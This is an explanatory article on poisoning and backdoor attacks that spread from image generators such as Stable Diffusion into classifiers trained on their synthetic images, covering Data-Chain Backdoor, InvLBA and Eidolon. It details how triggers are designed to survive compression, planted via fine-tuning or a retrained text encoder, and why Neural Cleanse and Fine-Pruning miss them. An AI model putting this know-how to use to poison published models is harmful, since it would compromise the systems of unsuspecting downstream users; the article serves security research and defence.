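# Security and poisoning risks of generative models used inside other learning systems

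## Generative models as parts of other systems, and how they can be attacked

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new data resembling its training data, such as images, video, sound or text. People often use this output directly, but engineers also feed it into other machine-learning systems, where faults in the data can cause further faults.

Suppose a team wants to train a classifier to tell aircraft types apart, but has only five labelled photographs of each type. The team can use a public text-to-image model, which draws a picture from a written description, to generate a hundred more pictures of each type, then train the classifier on the mixture. *Beyond Objects* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, after fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on the few real photographs. Adding the synthetic images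 raised the classifier's accuracy on test aircraft from 44.4% to 57.4%. On bird species, five real photographs per class plus synthetic ones did slightly better than ten real photographs, 75.8% against 74.6%. On pet breeds, where five photographs per class already gave about 93%, the synthetic images did not improve accuracy.

The classifier now depends on a text-to-image model that the team did not build. If someone has tampered with that model, the damage can reach the classifier even though nobody touched the team's code or its own photographs. This is a composed system, meaning one in which a trained model's output becomes another model's training data or input. The generator is the generative model in such a system, and the downstream model is the classifier, robot controller or language model that trains on the generator's output or receives it as input.

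### What generators do inside larger systems

Besides supplying training data, as in the aircraft example, a generator can act as a purifier for a classifier. It adds noise to each incoming image and then removes it before passing the image to the classifier. This is meant to remove small malicious changes along with the noise.

Some systems use a diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, to classify images. In one method, which needs no extra training, the model tries to reconstruct a photograph under each of several captions, and the caption that gives the best reconstruction becomes the answer. This is slow, and Yang and colleagues say that classifying one image from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, can take over ten minutes. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda (2025) tested a faster method, which keeps the diffusion model fixed and trains a small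 classifier on its internal features.

A world model predicts what an agent, such as a robot, will observe next if it takes a given action. Developers can use those predictions to train or test the agent's policy, the part that chooses actions from observations, without running a real robot each time. The policy can also use the predictions to plan.

Finally, a generator can replace stored training data. A model that learns tasks one after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing synthetic examples of the old classes into the new training data can counter this without storing the original images. When to add the synthetic images is an open choice, and *Can Synthetic Images Conquer Forgetting?* (2025) compares four schedules for combining them with real images in the first round of training.

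### How a diffusion model works

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) gives the easiest version of the diffusion method to follow. The method destroys images by adding noise in many small steps, and trains a network to reverse those steps.

The destruction follows a fixed formula. Let x₀ be a training image and ε a sheet of random noise of the same size. At step t the noisy image is

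xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As t grows, ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the image fades and noise replaces it. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. On their schedule, the image's weight, √ᾱₜ, is about 0.28 halfway through and below 0.01 at the end. The formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, so training does not have to compute the earlier steps.

For training, the computer picks an image, a step and a sheet of noise at random, and mixes them. The network sees only the noisy image and the step number, and has to predict the noise. The training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

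L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε̂ is the network's guess. Predicting the noise well requires knowing what the images underneath usually look like. Nothing in this loss separates a feature that belongs in the picture from one that somebody planted there. If every training image of a golf ball carries the same faint texture, a network that has learned the texture will predict the noise better than one that has not.

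Generation, or sampling, runs the other way. It begins with pure noise and repeats one step until an image remains:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) + σₜ · z

Here αₜ is the value for a single step, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the αs up to step t. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the computer subtracts a small part of it, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z (except at the last step).

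Many newer generators use a variant, flow matching. *Asuka-FM* (González, Olmos and colleagues, 2026) gives its loss compactly. The noisy image is a blend, (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, of an image x₀ and noise x₁, and the network predicts the difference x₁ − x₀. The arithmetic is simpler, but the network still learns whatever regularities the training images contain.

### The parts of a text-to-image model

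Running all this on full-size images is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that the strongest diffusion models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip to train, and that much of the effort went into details too fine for people to notice. Their answer was to compress the images first. Stable Diffusion and many later models follow this design, which has three main parts:

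- The autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent), and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image.
- The text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors.
- The denoiser is the diffusion model proper. It removes noise from the latent, and at each step it draws on the text vectors through a mechanism known as cross-attention, which lets each region of the image weigh the words of the prompt.

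The loss, ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖², is the same as before, except that the latent zₜ replaces the image and the prompt c is an extra input. The recogniser described earlier relies on this loss. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, computed it for every candidate caption at 50 noise levels and chose the caption with the smallest average error. The error covers the whole picture, including parts unrelated to the object. When the background changed, their diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP, a conventional model for matching images to text.

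An attacker can target any of the three parts, but the design makes some attacks harder. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, point out that compression blurs or erases fine pixel patterns, and that the denoiser tends to smooth them away as noise. A hidden mark that survives in ordinary training photographs may therefore be lost in a latent diffusion model, unless the attacker designs it to last.

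### Terms for the attacks

The US standards agency NIST maintains a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The latest version is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Five terms recur throughout research on composed systems.

- Poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Someone who relabels wolves as dogs in a public photo collection poisons the classifiers that learn from it.
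- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern is present. A backdoored traffic-sign classifier might read every sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker, which it takes for speed-limit signs.
- The trigger is the pattern that activates a backdoor. In the traffic-sign case it is the sticker; it can also be a faint texture across the whole image or an odd word in a prompt. "Speed limit" is then the target class, the label that the attacker wants for inputs with the trigger.
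- In a clean-label attack every poisoned example keeps its correct label. The attacker adds a texture to photographs of golf balls and leaves them labelled "golf ball". The classifier learns to associate the texture with golf balls, and later gives that label to a church with the same texture.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly at test time so that an unpoisoned model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that vision systems took for speed-limit signs.

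Correct labels matter a great deal when a generator produces the poison because, as Lu and colleagues observe, a user who asks for dogs and receives cats will eventually notice. A picture of a dog with an almost invisible texture added still looks like what the user asked for.

Researchers have mostly studied backdoors in generators and in classifiers separately. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors in diffusion models, describes the two threats as "non-overlapping and technically distinct". A backdoored face-recognition system might admit an intruder, while a backdoored image generator might produce offensive pictures despite a safety filter. This distinction holds for models that work alone, but not for a composed system in which the generator's pictures train the classifier.

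### How researchers measure success

Attack success rate is the share of triggered or manipulated inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants. If a tester puts the trigger on 1,000 images from outside the target class and the classifier assigns 900 of them to the target class, the rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker wants both to be high, since no one will deploy a classifier that performs badly on ordinary images.

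The success of a backdoor in the generator itself is harder to measure, because it depends on whether an image shows what the attacker intended. Lin and colleagues use either an image classifier or the language model GPT-4o to decide this, depending on the attack. Success rates are only roughly comparable between studies that judge images differently.

The usual score for image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A standard image network converts a set of real images and a set of generated ones into vectors, and the score compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

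FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. The score depends on the reference images. For example, the model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 5.24 against its test images. Because FID describes a large set of pictures as a whole, a rare planted image or a very faint texture may barely change it.

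### Three ways in

One way to attack these systems is through the generator's published weights, the numbers set during training. An attacker trains a generator with a hidden flaw, or alters a good one, and uploads it to a public site. The victim downloads it, generates images and trains a classifier on them in the normal way. NIST calls this model poisoning and, more broadly, a supply-chain attack.

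An attacker can also tamper with the data instead of the model, by planting images in a collection that someone else will use to train or fine-tune a generator. The person who publishes that generator may be honest and has no reason to suspect it.

The remaining route is through the inputs a generator receives in use, including prompts, reference images, photographs sent to a purifier and camera frames fed to a world model. An attacker can use this route even if the weights are clean, as in adversarial example attacks, which NIST calls evasion. Some attacks need two routes. For example, an attacker must first plant a backdoor in the weights that responds to a word in the prompt, and then someone must type that word.

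### Why teams reuse generators they cannot inspect

Developers reuse existing generative models mainly because training a new one is expensive. The Z-Image Team at Alibaba (2025) reported in *Z-Image* that its text-to-image model, which it presents as economical, required 314,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $628,000. The model has 6 billion parameters, while the open models the team compares it with have 20 to 80 billion. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing. Lu and colleagues put training a latent diffusion model on 200 ImageNet classes at hundreds of GPU-hours, and fine-tuning Stable Diffusion at one hour. Attackers can also save money by adapting an existing model.

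Small generators have become cheap to train from scratch. González and colleagues trained one with 206 million parameters on a single consumer graphics card in 149 hours, for $49.17. But they took the autoencoder from another developer's model, FLUX.2, and the text encoder from the company Liquid AI. A team that trains its own generator can therefore still depend on components from outside developers.

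Nobody can determine how a generative model will behave by reading its billions of weights, so access to them is not enough to tell whether it has been poisoned. The training data would help, but developers often keep it private. For example, Z-Image's weights are public, but its data pool includes large internal collections of copyrighted images.

### Early work on backdoored generators

*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) is the first systematic study of backdoors in deep generative models. An earlier attack, BAAAN, required heavy changes to the training process and did not suit models that were already trained. The study mainly covers generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass. The attacker picks one such list as the trigger, then alters the generator using a single loss that trains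 it to produce the attacker's image on the trigger and to behave like the original on all other inputs.

Two of their three methods needed only a trained generator, not its training data. They tried one on StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces and took more than 41 days to train on a V100 chip. Planting a picture of a stop sign in the model took less than one day on the same kind of chip and changed the pixels of ordinary outputs by just over 2% on average.

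Ordinary checks revealed little. On CIFAR-10, the clean generator had an FID of 51.4, and the two poisoned generators built from already trained models scored 51.5 and 51.6. Rawat and colleagues also drew a million samples from each small test generator and looked for the one closest to the planted image. In most cases, that sample was no closer than the nearest one from a clean generator. This is because, by their calculation, an image that appears only when all 128 random inputs are positive turns up about once in 3 × 10³⁸ draws.

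Searching backwards from a suspected image worked better, but the defender has to know roughly what to look for, and the search failed on some models with added hidden units. Examining the weights exposed the added units in the small models but not in StyleGAN. Rawat and colleagues recommended combining several checks and insisted on full access to the weights, since a defender who sees only outputs cannot find a backdoor built into the generator.

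Researchers who studied backdoored image generators were already worried about their use inside other systems. A company that had used such a generator to enlarge its training data might have to prove that no planted image had got in, or scrap every model trained on that data. But the backdoor is a weak attack on a classifier. A user who draws random inputs will almost never hit the trigger, which keeps the planted image hidden but also makes it unlikely to enter the training set.

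Diffusion models became the main subject of this research in 2023. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) credits BadDiffusion with the first backdoor planted in an unconditional diffusion model (one without prompts) by poisoning its data, and BadT2I with the first use of trigger words to backdoor a prompted one. According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BadT2I used a second, unmodified model as a teacher to keep ordinary prompts working. Some later methods needed only a handful of images, and EvilEdit needed no data or training because it directly edited a few parameters in the cross-attention layers. Nearly all of these attacks are activated by a trigger in the generator's input and produce a bad image. To backdoor a classifier through synthetic training data, an attacker needs a generator that puts the trigger into the images it produces for ordinary prompts, which Lu and colleagues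 set out to build.

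## Correctly labelled synthetic images that carry a trigger: Data-Chain Backdoor and InvLBA

Lu and colleagues' Data-Chain Backdoor spreads from a generator to classifiers trained on its images. The generator produces the images users request, but adds a faint pattern to those of one chosen class. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) describes Eidolon, an attack that also spreads a backdoor from one diffusion model to classifiers.

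### From the generator to the classifier

The attack has three stages. In the first, the attacker chooses a target class y′ and prepares a training set for the generator. Each image xᵢ with label yᵢ becomes

x̃ᵢ = τ(xᵢ) if yᵢ = y′, and x̃ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

where τ adds the trigger. The poisoned dataset is the collection of pairs (x̃ᵢ, yᵢ), so every label stays correct. The attacker trains a diffusion model on this set with the ordinary noise-prediction loss. With "golf ball" as the target class, the model learns the pattern along with the golf balls.

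In the second stage, the user downloads the model and generates images with ordinary class names as prompts. The pattern appears only in the images of golf balls.

In the third stage, the user trains a classifier on these images, usually together with some real photographs. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with golf balls, as in any clean-label attack.

The attack works only if the synthetic images contain the pattern. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in ImageNet classifiers, then trained smaller classifiers to copy the backdoored classifiers' outputs on ordinary photographs. A patch trigger that worked 99.1% of the time on the original classifier worked 0.1% of the time on the copy, whose training images did not contain the patch. Lee and colleagues avoided this loss by building a trigger from patterns that already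 occur in ordinary photographs, which kept a success rate of roughly 95% to 99% in the copies. Lu and colleagues instead make the generator put an artificial pattern into the data.

### How much of the training set carries the trigger

The poisoned share of the classifier's training set depends on three quantities. If there are K classes of equal size, a fraction s of the training images is synthetic, and a fraction q of the target class's synthetic images carries the trigger, then

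poisoned share = (1/K) × s × q

The main experiments used ten classes and equal numbers of synthetic and real images. When every synthetic image of the target class has the trigger, triggered images make up 1/10 × 1/2 × 1 = 5% of all images. Lu and colleagues also trained generators on sets in which only half of the target-class images had the trigger, which corresponds to 2.5%.

The signal is stronger within the target class than these figures suggest. When 5% of the whole training set is poisoned, half of the images labelled "golf ball" carry the pattern, and no other image does. For a user who trains only on synthetic images, the poisoned share would be 10%.

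### Generators trained from scratch

Lu and colleagues first trained a diffusion model on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used its output to train a standard image classifier. For comparison, they poisoned the real photographs at the same rates and trained a classifier directly on them.

They tried four existing clean-label attacks and one of their own:

- SIG lays regular stripes over the whole image.
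- LC makes the target-class images harder to recognise, so that the classifier relies more on the trigger.
- Narcissus uses a fine noise pattern, which the attacker optimises with the help of a substitute classifier.
- COMBAT trains a small network to produce a different fine pattern for each image.
- U-COMBAT, their own version of COMBAT, uses one pattern for the whole class.

Attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

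| Trigger | Direct poisoning, 5% | Through the generator, 5% | Direct poisoning, 2.5% | Through the generator, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7% | 79.8% | 93.3% | 65.2% |

At the higher poisoning rate, SIG and LC worked slightly better through the generator than by direct poisoning, while Narcissus did 35 percentage points worse. Halving the rate weakened the attack more when the poison passed through the generator. SIG lost 5 points under direct poisoning and 23 through the generator, while LC lost 31 points under direct poisoning and 58 through the generator. A generator trained on both clean and triggered images of golf balls reproduces the trigger less consistently, which fits other evidence that generated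 data can dilute poison.

The user would see little sign of the poisoning in the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy was 93.8% with real photographs alone, 94.5% with added images from a clean generator, and 94.2% to 94.4% with added images from the fully poisoned generators. A user who compared results with and without the synthetic images would conclude that the images had helped.

Image quality, measured by FID, barely changed either, at 9.0 for the clean generator and between 9.0 and 9.5 for the poisoned ones. Lu and colleagues describe their other quality measure, the Inception Score, as close to normal too, but with SIG it rose from 10.0 to 16.0. The score is higher when images are varied and a standard network classifies them confidently, so a rise would normally count as an improvement. Someone who had a clean generator for comparison might still find the jump odd.

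The attack was weaker on larger images. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 256 × 256 pixels, SIG's success rate fell from 75.6% under direct poisoning to 66.8% through a latent diffusion model, and U-COMBAT's fell from 74.5% to 51.6%. Clean accuracy was again higher than the 82.4% reached with real photographs alone. It was 84.4% with SIG, 85.6% with U-COMBAT and 86.2% with a clean generator.

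### Why coarse triggers survive better than fine ones

A latent diffusion model preserves broad stripes much better than fine patterns when it compresses and denoises an image. COMBAT's trigger also differs from image to image, so the generator has no single pattern to memorise.

Compression cannot be the whole cause, because Narcissus still lost more than a third of its success with the CIFAR-10 generator, which worked directly on pixels without an autoencoder. The training method is a likely explanation. A diffusion model learns from images at every level of noise, and regular stripes remain detectable at noise levels that completely hide a faint, irregular texture. The stripes therefore affect the loss at more noise levels, which gives the network more opportunity to learn them.

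All these generators were diffusion models. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether flow-based generators pass on backdoors in the same way.

### Planting the trigger in Stable Diffusion

Lu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning an existing model, which takes less compute. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ImageNet-10, with "golf ball" as the target class and plain class names as captions. With the COMBAT trigger, the resulting classifier at first had an attack success rate of only 2.5%, and the generator's images were poor, with an FID of 79. Three changes together raised the success rate to 46.5% and lowered the FID to 25, close to the 23 of a model fine-tuned on clean images.

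The most important of the three changes was to keep training on ordinary images of the other classes. Without it, the pattern also appeared in images of those classes. A pattern that appears in every class does not help the classifier recognise golf balls, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.2% even with the other two changes in place.

Lu and colleagues also replaced COMBAT's varying trigger patterns with a single pattern for the whole class. They optimised it to keep working after blurring, which imitates the effect of compression. Without this step, the attack's success rate was 26.4%.

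The last change added a penalty to the training loss whenever the model treated the clean and triggered versions of a golf ball too similarly, which made the model less likely to smooth the trigger away. This change contributed 7.8 points.

SIG reached 63.7% after fine-tuning, almost as high as the 66.8% from the generator trained from scratch. However, the tests differed, because in the fine-tuning experiments Lu and colleagues used a stronger trigger on the test images than they had planted in the generator. SIG was a quarter stronger, and the COMBAT-type trigger was two and a half times as strong. The success rates may therefore overstate how well fine-tuning carries the trigger.

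### Users with few real images

People with few photographs gain the most from synthetic images and are the most exposed to any trigger those images carry. Lu and colleagues tested this in two settings. In both, they trained a small classifier on features that a fixed, clean image model extracted from the pictures.

In the zero-shot setting, the user has no real training images. A small classifier was trained on features from CLIP, a fixed model that matches images to text, using synthetic CIFAR-10 images with "airplane" as the target class. Attack success reached 64.5% with U-COMBAT and 60.3% with SIG. A trustworthy feature extractor therefore does not prevent the attack if the last layer learns from poisoned images.

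The few-shot setting combined five real images per class with 800 from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model. By the formula above, almost 10% of such a training set could carry the trigger, twice the share in the main experiments. The backdoor still worked, and the synthetic images raised clean accuracy by more than 10%.

### Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning

Lu and colleagues tested two well-known defences on the classifiers trained on images from the fine-tuned generator. Neither stopped the attack, and the original studies of both defences help explain why.

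Neural Cleanse looks for a class that is suspiciously easy to reach. For each label, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to almost any image. The change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search balances success against the total size of the mask. If one label needs a far smaller mask than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor. The method computes an anomaly index by dividing the label's distance from the median mask size by the typical distance from that median, and flags the model if the index exceeds 2. In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2.

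Both of Lu and colleagues' triggers stayed under the threshold. The index for U-COMBAT through the generator was even lower than for ordinary COMBAT. Wang and colleagues had already found that their method stopped working on small traffic-sign images once a white square trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture. They assumed that people would notice such a big trigger, but left open the possibility of a large and less obvious one. Stripes or a faint texture across the whole image are triggers of this kind.

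Fine-Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) observed in *Fine-Pruning* that a backdoor often uses neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. The defender runs clean images through the classifier, deletes the least active neurons until accuracy begins to fall, and then briefly retrains the remaining network on clean data. This cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to 0%, a speech backdoor from 77% to 2%, and a traffic-sign backdoor from 99% to 29%.

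Liu and colleagues stressed that both pruning and retraining are necessary. An attacker can force normal behaviour and the backdoor into the same neurons, so that pruning damages both. Retraining then helps, because clean images activate the shared neurons and change their weights. But retraining alone often fails against a simpler backdoor, because clean images do not activate the neurons that hold it.

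When Lu and colleagues pruned their classifiers, they found no point at which clean accuracy was high and attack success was low. This would happen if the trigger shared neurons with ordinary image features. They describe only gradual pruning and do not mention retraining, so their result is only weak evidence about the complete defence.

Other evidence suggests that retraining is worth trying. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers on clean data after eight different clean-label attacks. The attacks' success rate fell to between 10% and 13% in every case. The lowest possible rate was about 10%, since a tenth of the test images already belonged to the target class. The retrained classifiers were 85% to 90% accurate, compared with 93% for a clean model. Yu and colleagues poisoned real photographs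 directly, and no one has shown that the result holds for triggers that come through a generator. Retraining also requires more clean images than a user with five per class has.

### InvLBA: adding the trigger during generation

An attacker may be able to interfere with the generation process without replacing the generator. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, InvLBA, which uses an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion. It targets tools that make several variations of each real photograph by adding noise to its latent, the compressed version of the image, and then removing the noise.

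Adding a known trigger to images after they have been generated works poorly. When Xiang and colleagues applied COMBAT to generated images, its average success rate across six datasets was 7.9%, compared with 22.7% on real photographs.

InvLBA instead changes the latent partway through generation. By then the main shapes are in place, and the remaining denoising steps make the change harder to see. The change is a scaling and shift of limited size, the same for every poisoned image. The attacker finds it by adjusting the scaling and shift until a substitute classifier assigns the altered images to the target class. The attacker alters a fifth of the target class's training images during generation and leaves all labels correct. With ten equal classes, this is 2% of the training set.

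To do this, the attacker must control the software that generates the images. The attacker also needs the victim's original photographs and a substitute classifier that resembles the victim's. The attacker uses the photographs both to find the trigger and to produce the variations. A company that offers data augmentation as a service would control the software and have the photographs.

### What the error bounds guarantee

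Clean-label backdoors pose a theoretical puzzle. No training example shows a church with the pattern and the label "golf ball", so it is not obvious that a classifier should make that mistake on new images. Yu and colleagues worked out conditions under which it will. Let α be the poisoned share of the target class, N the size of the training set and δ a small probability that the bound fails. In the form that Xiang and colleagues use, the classifier's error on the attacker's task is at most

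λ · O( (training loss + model complexity)/α + √(ln(1/δ)/(Nα)) + ε + τ + (λ − 1)/λ )

The O hides constant factors. The attack does best when ε and τ are close to 0 and λ is close to 1, and each of these has a concrete meaning:

- ε is small if a clean classifier no longer recognises target-class images once they have the trigger. A classifier in training then has to use the trigger to get them right.
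- λ is close to 1 if the trigger looks much the same on images of every class.
- τ is small if the backdoored classifier responds to the trigger in the same way with or without a picture behind it. Yu and colleagues show that this can happen when the trigger is a shortcut, a feature so simple that it separates poisoned images from clean ones easily.

Xiang and colleagues argue that only ε depends on whether the images are real or generated, and that it explains why older triggers fail on generated images. They measured a clean classifier's confidence in the correct label after adding the trigger. On their ImageNet-10 subset, it was 0.33 for real photographs with an older trigger, 0.45 for generated images with an older trigger, and 0.38 for InvLBA. On a set of pet breeds, the figures were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.23.

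These numbers only partly support the explanation. On the pet breeds, real and generated images differed by only 0.01, yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.1% to 4.4%. On ImageNet-10, InvLBA had a worse value than existing triggers on real photographs but a much higher success rate than any of them. The bound is also an upper limit on the attacker's error, so a higher bound allows the attack to fail but does not show that it will.

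A further bound concerns ordinary images. It says that the victim's clean error is at most

(4 − 2α)/(1 − α) · (ξ + 2η)

plus terms that shrink as the dataset grows. Here ξ is the substitute classifier's error on the poisoned training set, and η is the largest difference between its outputs and the victim's. At α = 20% the multiplier is 4.5, so even with identical classifiers, a 5% training error allows a clean error of 22.5% before the other terms. The proof also assumes a loss function that does not change too sharply. To argue that η can be small, Xiang and colleagues appeal to the fact that one neural network can in principle approximate another. This shows that a matching victim exists, and leaves open whether ordinary training would produce it.

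### How well InvLBA worked

The experiments support InvLBA more strongly than the theory does. With 100 real images per class, it succeeded 98.3% of the time on a small version of CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on a small version of CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Its success rate was 72.4% on the ImageNet-10 subset, 69.1% on pet breeds, 53.2% on the 102 classes of Caltech-101 and 39.9% on 196 types of car. The average across the six datasets was 71.7%, against 25.3% for the best existing attack, and clean accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points on each.

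The lead is that large partly because of the test conditions. Xiang and colleagues tuned the older attacks to be invisible and used very little data. On their small CIFAR-10 set, COMBAT succeeded only 10.8% of the time, which is about chance level with ten classes. With the full dataset, Lu and colleagues' direct poisoning with COMBAT succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The attacker did not need to know the victim's exact architecture. With ResNet-18 as the substitute model, InvLBA succeeded between 70% and 98% of the time in eight of nine tests on other kinds of classifier. In the ninth, on a vision transformer with ImageNet-10, it succeeded 50% of the time.

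Some of this success may not come from the backdoor. The attacker optimises the change so that a fixed classifier mistakes altered images for the target class, which is also how adversarial examples are made. The change might therefore fool a classifier trained only on clean data. Xiang and colleagues don't report a success rate against such a classifier, so we can't tell how much the poisoned training images add.

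People could not pick out the altered images. Xiang and colleagues told twenty participants what triggers usually look like, then asked them to find the poisoned image in groups of five. The participants chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing.

Neural Cleanse did not flag the classifiers on any of the three datasets tested. DataElixir, which uses a diffusion model to clean suspect training images, weakened the attack but did not stop it, so a trigger that formed during denoising can evidently survive further denoising. The attack's success rate fell from 98.3% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10, from 72.4% to 51.2% on ImageNet-10 and from 97.6% to 81.5% on CelebA.

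### What each attacker must control

The Data-Chain Backdoor requires less access to the victim. The attacker needs only a set of training images and a little computing time to fine-tune a public model, and can then upload the result. One upload can reach many users, and the attacker never sees their photographs or classifiers. COMBAT requires a substitute classifier, but SIG does not. The attacker cannot control how many synthetic images a user generates, how many real ones the user adds, or whether the user's task involves the target class, such as golf balls.

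InvLBA lets the attacker choose exactly which images to poison, but the attacker must operate inside one victim's data pipeline. The backdoor is also harder to use later. Xiang and colleagues define a triggered image as one that has gone through the same altered generation process. An attacker could put a file through that process before uploading it, but could not print the trigger on a sticker and hold it in front of a camera.

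Someone who runs an official copy of Stable Diffusion on their own computer, with software they trust, is safe from InvLBA, but is exposed to the Data-Chain Backdoor if they switch to a stranger's fine-tuned version. Comparing file checksums would reveal a poisoned model passed off as the official release, but not one openly published as an improved version, because its weights are supposed to be different.

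## Triggers in the user's prompt or conditioning image: Eidolon and ControlNet

Eidolon puts wrongly labelled images into a classifier's training data, whereas Lu and colleagues kept every label correct. Al Nahian and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion so that common misspellings of "cat", such as "ct", produce a picture of something else, for example a dog, with a patterned patch on it. A team that generates training images can take each label from the prompt, in which case its own software labels the picture as a cat.

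The classifier then trains on images of dogs without the patch, labelled "dog", and images of dogs with the patch, labelled "cat". The patch is the only consistent difference between them, so the classifier learns to associate the patch with "cat". An attacker can later add the patch to a photograph of a dog to make the classifier label it "cat". The attack uses one trigger for each backdoor, a word for the generator's and the patch for the classifier's.

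### How the attacker alters the model

The attacker designs the patch first. This step uses pictures of the victim classes, meaning the classes that the model will draw in place of cats. The attacker searches for a pattern Δ that makes CLIP classify these pictures as cats, adding it through a mask m as in Neural Cleanse. Stable Diffusion often failed to reproduce patterns found in this way, because its autoencoder distorted them. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore included the autoencoder in the search:

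x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · D(E(Δ))

E is the encoder and D the decoder. The search now finds patterns that still make CLIP answer "cat" after compression and decompression.

Next, the attacker fine-tunes the denoiser on a few patched pictures whose captions contain a made-up word. The denoiser learns to draw the patch whenever that word appears in the prompt.

No user would type the made-up word, so the attacker also retrains the text encoder. When a prompt contains the misspelling, the new encoder produces the vectors the original encoder would give for a patched dog. The attacker trains it to copy the original on ordinary prompts. On 100 prompts about dogs, the two encoders' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

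Al Nahian and colleagues also generated pictures with three other decoders, and the patch still appeared in the examples they show.

### Four tests for an attack that spreads

Al Nahian and colleagues propose four tests that a backdoored generator must pass to spread its backdoor to many classifiers:

- Clean data quality: ordinary prompts still produce good training images.
- Trigger consistency: prompts with the trigger word produce a consistent visual pattern on a picture of a different class.
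- Label correctness: these pictures pass when the user checks their labels with an off-the-shelf recognition model.
- Passive infection: a classifier that the user trains in the normal way learns the backdoor, without the attacker touching its data, labels or training.

Trigger consistency and label correctness are hard to satisfy together, since a label check should catch a dog in the folder of cats. Eidolon satisfies both because the attacker designs the patch so that a recognition model classifies the image as a cat, even though a person would still see a dog.

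Eidolon's effect on ordinary images is less clear. The FID between images from the original and altered models ranged from 8.3 to 16.8 across datasets. Al Nahian and colleagues consider this low, but they don't report the FID between two batches from the same model, which would also differ somewhat. The images remained useful for training, which is better evidence that the effect is small.

### Results on twelve classifier architectures

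The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and twelve classifier architectures, including small convolutional networks and vision transformers. Each classifier trained on 8% of the real labelled photographs plus a larger number of synthetic images. By default, 5% of the prompts contained a trigger word. Al Nahian and colleagues report the following results, with the change in clean accuracy given for one example architecture per dataset.

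| Dataset | Real images | Synthetic images | Average attack success | Clean accuracy, real images only → with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 99.5% | 80.5% → 83.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 96.1% | 40.2% → 51.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 8,000 | 20,000 | 94.4% | 34.7% → 46.5% |

The poisoned generator improved accuracy most on the two harder datasets, where users have the most reason to want synthetic images. One vision transformer's accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 13.2% to 23.7%, with an attack success rate of 90.7%.

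These success rates are for photographs from nine victim classes. Al Nahian and colleagues also put the patch on photographs from all the classes of CIFAR-100, most of which had not been used in the poisoning. The success rate fell to between 69% and 91%, depending on the architecture. The classifiers had evidently learned to respond to the patch itself, not just to patched versions of particular objects.

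Older backdoors, which aim only to make the generator produce a particular picture or style, hardly spread. In the same CIFAR-10 test, a version of BadT2I that adds a pattern of pixels reached 12.9%, and four other attacks stayed below 7%.

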